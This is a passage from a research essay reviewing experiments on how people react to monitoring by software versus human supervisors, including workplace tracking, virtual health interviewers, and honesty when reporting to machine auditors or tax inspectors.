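Adding an analyst also means somebody at the company knows what the badge recorded. *Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of that knowledge, using scenarios about managers' access to monitoring data. Access lowered acceptance and increased employees' anxiety about evaluation and their sense that their privacy had been invaded. Neither a good relationship with the manager nor support from a works council softened the reaction, but employees who believed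 strongly in open data within companies minded less.

In the business-school publication Darden Ideas to Action, Raveendhran advises employers to consider fully automating tracking so that employees experience it as informational. The experiments support this only if the employer keeps people from viewing the data, since participants were reacting to an explicit assurance that no person would see it. Few employees can check such an assurance. The 2021 paper also warns that people who feel less judged may agree to much more intrusive tracking without considering where the data could go.

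### What people tell a virtual interviewer

Evidence from health interviews in which people actually talked to the software supports the same mechanism. In a 2014 experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual human, an animated interviewer that asks questions aloud and nods as it listens. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told others that a researcher in the next room was controlling it and could see and hear them.

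Whatever participants had been told, a hidden operator chose the interviewer's questions and nods in some sessions, and the software ran by itself in others. Participants who thought they were talking to a computer averaged 16.54 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, against 18.61 for those who thought a person was listening. They also made less effort to present themselves in a good light. Whether a person was in fact listening made no detectable difference to either measure. Some participants were therefore less afraid of being judged because they believed they were alone with a machine, even though an operator heard every word.

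The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.75 for the difference in fear, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The analysis also covers only 154 of the 239 people recruited. The exclusions include everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the interviewer, so the results describe people who accepted what the researchers told them. One participant who had heard about the researcher next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

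People who report less fear don't necessarily reveal more, but a companion journal article led by Gale Lucas, *It's only a computer* (2014), found that observers rated people who believed the interviewer was automated as more willing to disclose. For *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues interviewed National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The 24 soldiers in the analysis reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which goes into their military record.

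Participants also reported more to the interviewer than on an anonymous copy of the form. Fear of judgement does not explain this second gap well, because the anonymous form offered much the same protection. The researchers attribute it to the rapport that the interviewer built by nodding and expressing sympathy. A larger second sample showed a similar gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

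Unlike employees whose badges record their tone of voice, the participants in these interviews chose what to reveal. Automating workplace monitoring may therefore give employees less relief than people feel with a virtual interviewer.

### Less pressure and less effort

Pressure from a human watcher can also make people work harder, so removing it may reduce their output. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paid 244 people to position sliders on a screen. Before each round, either a person in the role of employer or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum number to be paid. When the employer imposed the minimum, workers completed about 2.4 more sliders per round than workers whose employer had not. When the algorithm imposed it, output did not change. The difference between these two effects fell just short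 of statistical significance.

In an exploratory analysis, workers also viewed control by the employer more negatively than control by the algorithm. This is consistent with fear of being judged, but it could also be because an employer who chooses to impose a minimum shows distrust of the worker, whereas a minimum imposed by an algorithm doesn't reveal what the employer thinks.

By contrast, in an online experiment with a real work task, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026, *When an AI Judges Your Work*) found that people who knew AI would judge their work produced more of it, but at lower quality for a given quantity. Participants may have taken less care because no person would think badly of them, or guessed that an AI grader rewards volume.

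### When people want a human watcher

*When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2024) reports a second set of experiments, on people who track themselves by choice. Across four studies, 2,601 US adults rated products such as sleep trackers and fitness watches, in which either an algorithm or a person analysed the data. Participants in the first three studies again preferred software (d between 0.33 and 0.44).

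Fear of judgement explained less of the preference for software than the theory implies. Less worry about judgement accounted for 0.21 of the 0.74 points by which people favoured software in the sleep study, and for 0.14 of 0.77 points in the first fitness study. In the second fitness study, people favoured software by 0.59 points, but the researchers detected no such effect. An unplanned analysis found the expected pattern among women but not among men, a result that a new study would need to confirm. The preference was also weaker among people who were satisfied with their fitness, as one would expect if they had less to fear from an analyst's opinion.

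In the fourth study, the preference reversed when the goal changed. Its 801 participants imagined that a device tracked their dance training and that either an algorithm or an expert coach analysed the data. Participants who imagined dancing to lose weight preferred the algorithm (4.39 against 3.84), while those who imagined preparing to compete on the television programme *Dancing with the Stars* preferred the coach (5.06 against 4.07). In a follow-up test, people thought the coach equally knowledgeable in both cases, so perceived expertise probably does not explain the reversal.

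The competitors would face judges whichever tracker they used, so avoiding the coach's opinion would have protected them from very little. A coach could also help them prepare. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people in this position value a human watcher for taking circumstances into account, for example by praising a good session that began badly. Employees whose results are used to decide their pay will also be evaluated either way. But the analysts in the workplace experiments were not there to help employees succeed, and in Experiment 3 people still preferred software.

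## Fear of being misread and resistance to evaluation by software

The dancers who preferred a coach may have wanted someone who would take their circumstances into account. People whose pay or grades depend on monitoring have even more reason to want this, and many doubt that software can do it. Schlund and Zitek based a theory on that doubt. In their four studies, people felt more controlled by software than by a person and resisted it more, which is roughly the opposite of what Raveendhran and Fast had found.

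### From expecting to be misread to resisting

Suppose the call-centre agent interrupts a customer who has started to read out a card number. She expects a supervisor who hears the call to understand why. If a program scores her calls and sets her bonus, she may expect it only to count the interruption. The safe course is then never to interrupt, even when she should. She feels controlled because she is choosing her behaviour to suit what she thinks the program can recognize. Raveendhran and Fast would predict that she would be just as guarded under a supervisor, but out of fear of the supervisor's bad opinion.

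Decontextualization means judging behaviour from data without the circumstances that explain it. Schlund and Zitek draw on earlier research in which people expected algorithms to do this, and to make no allowance for what is unusual about a person. They also cite evidence that people are too confident about human judges, overestimating how well they understand other people's decisions and how well others can read their intentions, an error known as the illusion of transparency. The supervisor might also misread the interruption, so the agent's preference for the supervisor is not evidence that supervisors judge calls more accurately.

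The last step in the theory is psychological reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. People may break the rules or criticize whoever imposed them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Yost and colleagues in which employees who reacted this way to electronic monitoring also reported stronger intentions to behave counterproductively at work.

When software monitors an exam for signs of cheating, a student who looks at the ceiling to think can't know whether it will treat this as a glance at hidden notes. One student quoted by Schlund and Zitek said of her movements that "what I think is natural, they're going to flag." Another said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Sitting rigidly does nothing to prevent cheating. These students gave up harmless movements because they did not trust the software to recognize them as harmless.

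*Study* (Dean, 2024), a Cornell University news release, reports that exam monitoring during the pandemic led to protests and lawsuits. It also mentions an investment bank that in 2020 quickly dropped a trial of software that alerted staff who took too many breaks. Neither case shows that people would have minded a human monitor less. Students may object to being filmed at home whoever watches the film, and bank staff would also dislike having a manager time their breaks. Schlund and Zitek needed experiments to separate the effect of who does the monitoring from the effect of being monitored at all.

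### Recalled episodes and live monitoring

In Study 1, 107 adults in the United States wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them, and about a time when a person had. On seven-point scales, they recalled having less autonomy under AI (2.81 versus 3.32) and a stronger wish to criticize, trick or escape the monitoring (3.54 versus 2.93, d = 0.31). The difference in autonomy could account for about half of the difference in the wish to resist.

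Participants chose which episodes to describe, so the two kinds of monitoring probably differed in more than whether software or a person did it. For example, someone might have compared a program that logged every keystroke with a manager who dropped in twice a year. The study is useful for showing how people remember both kinds of monitoring as they experienced them, but it can't show that software caused the difference.

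Study 2 put 157 students under live monitoring on a video call. Small groups first had three minutes to think of themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or the "AI Technology Feed" account appeared to monitor them. Each group then received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Afterwards the students spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for one part of the park, and had a chance to comment on the study.

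Students under apparent software monitoring criticized the monitoring more often than those monitored by the assistant (30.9% versus 6.6%). They also came up with fewer attractions than the assistant's group, averaging 6.07 versus 8.37 (d = −0.52).

The message was scripted, and every group received it after exactly three minutes, however many ideas it had, so it must have seemed plainly wrong to some groups. Some of the published complaints about the software are about being misread. One student objected that it "wasn't that accurate", and another that "the AI monitor went off" when people were only trying to think. By contrast, a student who criticized the human assistant's monitoring complained of unkindness rather than error, saying that the repeated message "was not nice". These are only a few examples, but they fit the theory well.

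The two conditions also differed in ways unrelated to who was monitoring. The assistant met the students at the start, left, and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the software account stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. Study 3 removed these differences. Its 117 participants saw either the assistant's name or "AI Technology Feed" on a screen without video, and both accounts stayed throughout and sent written messages.

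| | Software | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2: criticized the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Study 3: criticized the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Study 2: ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Study 3: ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |

The difference in criticism fell from about 24 percentage points to 12, and the difference in ideas fell from 2.30 to 1.56 (d = −0.43). Part of the effect in Study 2 may therefore have come from how the message was delivered, though the samples also differed. The remaining effect is harder to explain by anything other than what participants believed about their monitor.

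The difference in complaints could also exaggerate the difference in how much participants minded the two kinds of monitoring. Anyone who disliked the assistant's monitoring would have had to criticize a named person in comments to that person's own research team, and some may have kept quiet out of politeness. They would have had no such reason to hold back criticism of the program.

### Why output fell

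Schlund and Zitek expected participants to hold back ideas to regain control, but low autonomy in Study 3 predicted only whether they complained. Once the analysis accounted for autonomy, the type of monitor no longer predicted complaints. The two groups differed by 1.56 ideas, and autonomy accounted for about 0.04 of that difference.

Even the result for criticism is fragile, because it depends on seven complaints, all from participants monitored by software. With no complaints in the other group, a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of software monitoring from the effect of feeling less autonomous.

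Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may instead have felt uneasy about the software or had trouble concentrating. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), students considered AI that would sense how they were doing in class and step in if they seemed to be struggling. Sixty-six of them raised concerns about disruption to their learning or loss of control over it, including that the monitoring itself would distract them.

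Other experiments don't show that output generally falls when software monitors or evaluates work. Control by an algorithm left output unchanged in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider task. In an experiment by Almog and colleagues, expecting an AI judge led workers to produce more, but with somewhat lower quality. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as language models, but this did not appear to explain the change.

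The slider task leaves little to misread, because a slider is either in the right place or not, whatever the circumstances. Workers rated the decision to impose a minimum as less benevolent when a person made it than when an algorithm did (51.3 against 58.0 out of 100), and they also reported lower motivation when a person made it (3.39 against 3.81 out of 5). These results fit the idea that people object to software mainly when it has to interpret them, but they are only suggestive, because the algorithm decided whether to impose the minimum and did not watch anyone.

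Knowing that feedback comes from software can also affect output in a real workplace. In a field experiment first published in 2021, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* separately measured two effects and found that using AI to generate feedback raised employees' productivity, while telling them about it reduced their productivity. A company that only compared output before and after installing such a system would measure the combined effect, and could conclude that its staff did not mind getting feedback from software.

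### Changing the purpose of the monitoring

Schlund and Zitek expected people to worry less about being misread when nothing depended on the result. They give the example of a smartwatch that counts steps and misses a bicycle ride. Someone who wears it for their own benefit knows about the ride and can ignore the error. If an insurer uses the count to set a discount, the wearer can't ignore the error and may walk when they would rather cycle.

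The 814 people in Study 4 imagined selling products by telephone. They read that either an algorithm or a human would analyse a sample of their completed calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them developmental feedback. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how autonomous they would feel and how strongly they would intend to quit.

| Purpose | Autonomy: software | Autonomy: human | Intention to quit: software | Intention to quit: human |
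|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 2.49 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Developmental | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

To see whether purpose changed the reaction to software in particular, one compares the gap between software and human in each row:

- With an evaluative purpose, 2.49 − 2.85 = −0.36.
- With a developmental purpose, 3.18 − 3.03 = +0.15.
- The difference between the two gaps is −0.36 − 0.15 = −0.51.

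This last figure is the interaction. Changing the purpose from developmental to evaluative lowered autonomy by 0.69 points under software but by only 0.18 under a human analyst, a difference of about half a point. In standard deviations, the interaction is −0.43, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.15.

Schlund and Zitek explain the small gain under human monitoring the same way Raveendhran and Fast would. A person who reviews the calls may think poorly of the seller even if the company does nothing with the results, so feedback from a person still feels partly like an evaluation.

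The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for the separate comparisons. Software reduced autonomy when the purpose was evaluative, but its advantage of 0.15 points under a developmental purpose could easily be due to chance. Both differences in intention to quit could also be due to chance, although the one under an evaluative purpose came close to statistical significance. The study is good evidence that a developmental purpose removes the disadvantage of software, but weak evidence that it creates an advantage.

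Autonomy explains the intention to quit much better than it explained the number of ideas. Intention to quit was 0.91 points higher for each point less of autonomy. The 0.36-point gap in autonomy under an evaluative purpose therefore predicts a difference of 0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33 points in intention to quit, and the actual difference was 0.28. However, as in Raveendhran and Fast's mediation analysis, a general dislike of the job could have affected both ratings.

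An employer can't get this benefit just by calling monitoring developmental. Lu concludes that developmental framing helps when employers keep the feedback separate from automatic discipline. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer describes monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. They add that some monitoring, such as facial recognition to catch wrongdoing, would be hard to present as developmental.

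All four studies predate ChatGPT. Participants' ideas of what an algorithm could understand came from exam monitors, keystroke counters and similar tools. People who have since used a language model to explain a joke or discuss a family quarrel may have higher expectations of how well software can interpret context. They may also have received confidently worded answers based on a misreading of what they said.

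### Decontextualization among crowdworkers

Schlund and Zitek's main results concern autonomy and resistance, and they inferred the fear of being misread from earlier research. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) followed 435 European crowdworkers, who do tasks for clients through online platforms, over three rounds of questions and asked them directly about decontextualization.

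Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. These views in turn predicted whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. The links with lower trust and fairness were stronger among workers who thought the surveillance took their behaviour out of context. This supports the idea that people resent software more when they expect it to miss the circumstances behind their behaviour.

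By contrast, surveillance had a weaker link with privacy concerns where workers perceived more decontextualization. A likely reason is that a system that records only ratings and completion times reveals little about the worker. Its evaluations may be unfair because they lack context, but adding context would require collecting more personal information. For example, a platform could evaluate a slow worker more fairly if it took into account that her child was ill, but it would then hold private information about her family.

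The survey can't show whether crowdworkers would prefer a human supervisor, because it did not compare human and automated supervision. It also can't fully establish cause and effect, even with three rounds, because workers who already distrust a platform may be quicker to notice its surveillance and call it unfair.

People can also accept monitoring while resisting being reduced to data. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnographic study of an Amazon warehouse, describes the tricks workers used against a system that tracked their labour and represented it as numbers. Two of the three patterns it identifies combine resistance with consent, so a worker who games the system has not necessarily rejected it.

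### Why two sets of experiments disagree

Raveendhran and Fast found that people felt more autonomous when monitored by software than by humans, while Schlund and Zitek found that they felt less autonomous. Three differences in study design might explain the conflicting results. The autonomy questions can't explain them, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their scale from Raveendhran and Fast's.

| Study | Options each person considered | Purpose | More favourable reaction |
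|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast, Experiment 2 | Both | Feedback | Software |
| Raveendhran and Fast, Experiment 3 | One | Feedback | Software |
| Raveendhran and Fast, Experiment 3 | One | Company decisions | Software |
| Schlund and Zitek, Study 1 | Both, from memory | Evaluation | Human |
| Schlund and Zitek, Studies 2 and 3 | One | Evaluation | Human |
| Schlund and Zitek, Study 4 | One | Evaluation | Human |
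| Schlund and Zitek, Study 4 | One | Feedback | No clear difference |

Raveendhran and Fast mostly described monitoring meant to give employees feedback, while Schlund and Zitek mostly described monitoring meant to evaluate them. Study 4 shows that this difference in purpose matters, but it does not fully explain the papers' different results. In Raveendhran and Fast's Experiment 3, software led human monitoring by 0.47 points when the purpose was developmental and by 0.32 when it was evaluative, and the 0.15-point change could be due to chance.

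A narrower version of this explanation may still be right, since participants in that experiment could imagine a manager making the decisions. People may accept software that informs a decision but object when its evaluation alone determines the outcome. Zitek told Cornell's news service that the problem arises when "an evaluation is happening automatically, straight from the data", and people cannot add context. But Study 4 also did not say who would act on the algorithm's evaluation, so neither experiment tests this version.

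The studies differ in whether the person joins the software or replaces it. Raveendhran and Fast's human condition always added an analyst to the software, so choosing software meant having one fewer watcher. In Schlund and Zitek's live studies, the assistant replaced the software, so neither group had an extra watcher.

This fits those experiments well but fits Study 4 less well, where the company recorded the calls in both conditions and only the analyst changed. The amount of data may help explain the difference. An analyst who listens to a few calls does what call-centre supervisors have long done, while one who follows an employee's smartwatch readings all day learns things that supervisors did not previously know. Employers can also influence whether workers see software as replacing human surveillance or intensifying it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests that clear rules may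 lead people to see it as a replacement.

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), a preregistered experiment, compared using AI monitoring in place of human supervisors with using it alongside them. Each of 2,172 Dutch adults read about a workplace that was introducing human safety supervisors, AI monitoring alone, or AI monitoring with human supervisors. The figures below are differences from human supervisors alone, in standard deviations.

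| Perceived quality of the job | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Value to society | −0.10 | −0.10 |

AI with supervisors came out neither better nor worse than AI alone. It should have come out worse if people mainly dislike having a person look at their data, and better if they mainly want a person to supply context. Participants also thought both arrangements with AI were less respectful of privacy and dignity than human supervision, though just as effective.

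The result supports half of the explanation. People preferred the human option when it involved no software, as they did in Schlund and Zitek's live studies. But adding a person to the software, which put people off in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, did not do so here. The setting may explain the difference, since people have less reason to fear being thought badly of by a supervisor who checks for unfastened helmets than by an analyst who studies how they talk in meetings. Another possible reason is that Nikolova asked about job quality rather than willingness to be monitored. Human supervisors offer guidance and company, which can make a job seem better even to someone who dislikes being watched.

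Seeing the software and human options side by side may have enlarged the preference for software in Raveendhran and Fast's first two experiments. But it can't explain why experiments disagree, because people favoured software in some and a human in others, whether they saw one option or both.

The two sets of experiments also differed in how much reason they gave participants to doubt the monitoring's accuracy. In Experiments 1 and 5, Raveendhran and Fast told participants that the product brought large gains whoever analysed the data, which left little reason to worry about being misread. Schlund and Zitek gave no such assurances, and in their live studies the software told people who were busy thinking that they weren't doing enough. This can't be the whole explanation, since Raveendhran and Fast's other experiments promised no such gains, but it may have made each set of experiments more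 likely to find the fear it was designed to study.

Someone can dread a colleague's opinion and a program's mistakes at the same time. Raveendhran and Fast themselves cite research, co-written by Fast, in which people evaluated by algorithms found the process reductive and unfair. Which fear matters more will depend on how much the behaviour needs explaining and how much the colleague's opinion counts. Students in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* had both fears about a system that would notify a teacher whenever it classified them as struggling, because the teacher would then form an impression of them from the software's guess.

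### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed the task or the outcome as well as the watcher, so none of them is a direct replication of Schlund and Zitek. A better test would hold the data constant and vary only who interprets it. A company could hire temporary call-centre staff, record ten calls a week for each of them, and pay a bonus that depends on the results. It would assign each worker at random to one of three arrangements:

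- A supervisor listens to the ten calls, and no program analyses them.
- A program analyses the ten calls, and nobody listens to them.
- A program analyses the ten calls, and a supervisor listens to them and sees its scores.

Within each arrangement, the bonus would depend for half of the workers on the length of the calls, which leaves little to interpret, and for the other half on politeness, which leaves a great deal. The explanations then make different predictions:

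| What people mainly mind | Least acceptable arrangement | Effect of basing the bonus on politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's low opinion | Either one with a supervisor | Makes the supervisor less acceptable |
| Being misread by software | Program alone | Makes the program alone less acceptable |
| An extra watcher | Program with supervisor | Little |
| Any use of software | Either one with a program | Little |

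The researchers would ask workers two separate questions, one about how likely the monitor was to misunderstand them and one about how much they worried about the monitor's or supervisor's opinion of them. They would also count complaints, resignations and completed calls, because stated intentions and output can change in different directions.

The experiment would need to be large. In a comparison of four equal groups of n people, the standard error of an interaction is about 2/√n standard deviations. Schlund and Zitek had about 200 people per group, which gives 0.14 and explains their wide confidence interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2, about half the size of theirs, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.07, or roughly 800 people per group. With six groups, that is about 4,800 workers. A smaller study could still detect a large effect, but a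 null result would be only weak evidence that there is no interaction.

After the workers had rated their own arrangement, the researchers could describe the other two and let the workers give up part of their bonus to switch. This would show how much of the preference appears only when people can compare arrangements, and whether they would pay for it.

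## Honesty when the checker is a machine

Employers and tax authorities monitor people partly to keep them honest. People who feel less judged by software may mind its monitoring less, but may also find lying to it easier.

Two things restrain someone who could gain from a lie: the risk of being caught and penalised, and the shame of having another person know or suspect the lie. Suppose call-centre agents log their own resolved complaints and earn a bonus for each one. If software audits the logs as often as a supervisor did, with the same penalty, the risk stays the same. But the agents may feel less shame, because nobody at the company need form an opinion of an agent who pads the log. Deterrence, which means people giving up forbidden behaviour because they expect to be caught, could then weaken even though the agents are no more likely to get away with padding the log.

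### Lies that nobody can detect

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, removed the material risk. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each toss they reported as successful. Nobody else saw the coin. Some students reported to an experimenter by voice call or text chat, and others to a machine, either an online form or an automated phone line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

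The researchers couldn't tell whether any one student had lied, but they could estimate how often a group lied. On average, students succeed on half of their tosses. If they report a share m of their unsuccessful tosses as successes, their reported success rate is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1.

| Reported to | Successes reported | Failures misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter, by voice | 53.5%, 54.0% | 7.6% |
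| Experimenter, by chat | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0%, 61.3% | 23.4% |

The researchers ran two of the conditions twice, a year apart, and got almost the same results both times. When no human was listening, hearing a human voice made little difference.

Students lied to the experimenters too, but kept their lies believable. Eight or more successes occur by chance about 5.5% of the time, but students reported them 8.4% of the time to a person and 20.9% of the time to a machine. They reported six or seven successes about equally often to both. Students had no punishment to fear, so this pattern fits a worry about looking dishonest.

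In a second experiment, participants reported one round of coin tosses and then chose whether to report another by call or by form. They were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. An organization that offers both channels may therefore find that its less honest customers tend to choose the automated one.

Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, had people report the result of a private random draw to a chatbot or to a human. People were least honest with a chatbot that showed no agency, the capacity to act on one's own judgement, and most honest with a human who showed it. But they were as honest on a plain online form as in a chat with a human, whereas in the Zurich study people lied most on the form. Removing the human therefore doesn't reliably make people lie more. Perhaps some people see filling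 in a form as reporting to whoever runs the study.

### Adding a check and a penalty

In these experiments the machine only received reports. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, by the economists Marius Protte and Behnud Mir Djawadi, describes an experiment in which the machine also checked them. The experiment is a variant of the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty in which people report a random number that only they have seen.

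Each of 170 students at Paderborn University drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and typed the number into a computer. One student in each of the ten sessions won €15 times the number they reported. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were 2s. All but one student drew a 2, and the other drew a 1 and reported it honestly, so any report above 2 was a lie.

The winner's report then went through a check:

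1. The checker drew a number from 1 to 10. If it was higher than the report, the winner received the full prize and nobody looked at the card.
2. Otherwise the winner had to show the card. If it matched the report, the winner received the full prize.
3. If it did not match, the checker drew a number from 1 up to the reported number. If this was no higher than the number on the card, the winner still received the full prize. If it was higher, the prize fell to €7.50 times the number on the card, half of what an honest report would have earned.

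An experimenter drew numbered balls for some students, and a program drew the numbers for others. Some students read these rules before they reported. The rest learned only that an experimenter or an algorithm would decide whether to check the card and, after a mismatch, whether to reduce the prize. The actual procedure was the same in all four conditions.

### What a lie was worth

For a student who drew a and reported r, the chance of a check was r/10. The chance of a penalty after a check was (r − a)/r. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of (r − a)/10, so each step of exaggeration added ten percentage points to the risk. The expected prizes for a student who had drawn a 2, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also derives, were:

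| Report | Full prize | Chance of penalty | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | €30 | 0% | €30 |
| 3 | €45 | 10% | €42 |
| 4 | €60 | 20% | €51 |
| 5 | €75 | 30% | €57 |
| 6 (full lie) | €90 | 40% | €60 |

The last row comes from 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, so a full lie earned €30 more on average than honesty. The calculation uses only the card, the report and the penalty, so the gain was the same whether a person or a program did the checking. Students who cared only about their average winnings would have reported a 6 to either one.

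Students who disliked risk had a reason to stop earlier. Going from 5 to 6 added only €3 to the expected prize and raised the chance of a penalty from 30% to 40%. The stakes were also lower than the prizes because each session had about 17 people and only one winner. Before students knew who would win, a €30 gain for the winner was worth less than €2 to each of them.

### Larger lies to a machine with hidden rules

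| | Human, rules known | Machine, rules known | Human, rules hidden | Machine, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52% | 51% | 60% | 42% |
| Partial lie | 35% | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Full lie | 13% | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Average overstatement among liars | 2.26 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.73 |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost identically towards the experimenter and the program. When the rules were hidden, those who lied to the program told larger lies than those who lied to the experimenter (d = 0.75, p = 0.044). Most students who reported to the program were either honest or claimed the maximum.

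The share of students who lied at all did not differ detectably across the four conditions. It varied much more with gender (36% of women and 64% of men lied) and with willingness to take risks.

The comparison of lie sizes under hidden rules includes only 39 liars, but the difference remains when honest students are counted too. The average overstatement is then 2.2 for the program and 1.2 for the experimenter. Students claimed about €32 more than they were due from the program and €18 more from the experimenter.

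Hidden rules probably widened the gap, but by how much is very uncertain. The gap was significant under hidden rules and not under known rules, which does not by itself show that the two gaps differ. A rough test using the counts compares them directly. Full lies were 26 percentage points more common towards the program with hidden rules and 3 points less common with known rules, a difference of 29 points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 53). The researchers also chose not to preregister their hypotheses, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a finding.

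The machine condition was also only partly automated. The program drew the numbers, but winners selected for a check had to show their cards to the experimenter. Liars could still be embarrassed in front of a person, so the experiment may understate how much people would lie if software handled everything.

### Why the rules mattered

Hiding the rules removed the reason to tell a partial lie. Students who knew the rules could see that claiming a 4 was safer than claiming a 6, but those who didn't might assume that every lie carried the same risk, so the largest would pay best. Partial lies did become less common with both checkers, as this explanation predicts, but it doesn't account for why so many more students told the full lie to the program.

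Shame could explain it. When students knew the rules, the experimenter only drew balls from an urn and had nothing to decide. When the rules were hidden, the instructions called the same steps "decisions", so students could imagine a person deciding whether their report looked suspicious and whether to forgive them. An outrageous claim is more embarrassing in front of a judge than in front of someone running a lottery. If so, hiding the rules changed both the odds and the role the human checker seemed to play, and a study that separated the two would be useful.

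The students' answers don't support another possible explanation, that they expected a program to miss more lies. In each condition, between 83% and 91% thought humans were more prone to error than programs. Liars whose checker was the type they considered more error-prone did tell larger lies, so students should have told larger lies to the experimenter than to the program. However, nobody asked the students how likely they thought they were to be caught, so this belief could still have played a part.

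Two tax experiments fit the pattern. In *Evading the algorithm*, Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023) had 300 online participants play 15 rounds with each of three tax inspectors, described as a human, a simple algorithm and a complex AI that mimicked human decisions. The order varied. Participants who evaded tax gained five tokens if they weren't inspected and lost ten if they were. All three inspectors were the same program, which replayed inspections from an earlier study, and participants did not know how often it would inspect.

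| Share of decisions to evade | "Human" | "Simple algorithm" | "Complex AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–15 | 34.1% | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| Rounds 16–30 | 30.0% | 37.2% | 32.5% |
| Rounds 31–45 | 27.6% | 34.2% | 28.2% |

The program inspected between 40% and 60% of the time on average, so evading lost participants an average of one to four tokens a round against every inspector. Participants may have evaded less later because they had learned this. By the end, they evaded almost exactly as often under the supposed AI as under the supposed human, but they still evaded more under the simple algorithm.

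In *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, Murakami and Taguchi (2022) gave participants a table of recommended audit probabilities. The computer auditor followed the table, and human auditors could consult it. Taxpayers declared 78.1% of their income to a human and 76.1% to the computer. The gap appears in their regressions but is small, which would make sense if the type of checker matters less to people who know the odds of an audit.

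The gap in this study was larger among participants who scored as prosocial, meaning they gave more weight to other people's payoffs. They declared 84.5% to a human and 77.6% to the computer. Murakami and Taguchi attribute this to sympathy with the human auditor, who was a fellow participant. Sympathy is a separate motive from shame, and it also disappears when the auditor is a computer.

### Whether to publish the rules

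Protte and Mir Djawadi recommend transparency where machines do the checking. In their experiment, the average overstatement across all students was 2.2 when the program's rules were hidden and 1.2 when students knew them. With a human checker, the average barely differed (1.2 with hidden rules and 1.1 with known ones), because students who knew the rules told smaller lies but were slightly more likely to lie.

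Tax authorities often take the opposite view. According to Murakami and Taguchi, the US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns, and has asserted that taxpayers comply more when they are unsure how far they can go. Italy's tax agency, by contrast, has disclosed part of an audit rule it adopted in 1998.

The experiment doesn't settle this dispute, because its rules were unusually safe to publish. They made large lies riskier than small ones, so students who knew the rules had a reason to keep their lies small. A tax authority that announced it would check only deductions above €1,000 would give people a reason to claim €999. Publishing the penalties and the overall audit rate is less risky than publishing the threshold that triggers an audit.

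### Drivers on ride-hailing platforms

Taxi drivers can cheat passengers by taking a longer route. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) compared New York taxi and Uber trips that began and ended at the same places within 15 minutes of each other. On airport routes where both charged by distance, taxi drivers drove 8% further than Uber drivers on average, and the gap was wider when the passenger came from out of town. There was no gap on short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns little, or on trips to and from JFK airport, where taxis charge a flat fare. The longer routes were therefore probably not just the result of worse navigation. Drivers who switched from taxis to Uber also took more efficient routes after the switch.

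This is good evidence that monitoring can reduce cheating, but it doesn't show that software deters people as well as a person does. Uber passengers can follow the route on their own phones, and they rated 73.5% of trips. Drivers were therefore watched by a passenger who could easily complain. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often for an inefficient route, while taxi passengers complained about one trip in 6,356. One of the researchers worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

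Uber drivers still responded to financial incentives while being monitored. In another version of the study, Liu and colleagues found that they were more likely to take detours on airport routes when surge pricing, which multiplies fares at busy times, was high. An early version of *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites this as indirect evidence that algorithmic monitoring can encourage misconduct. A simpler explanation is that drivers earned more for each extra mile during surges, and the study's main result suggests that algorithmic monitoring discourages misconduct.

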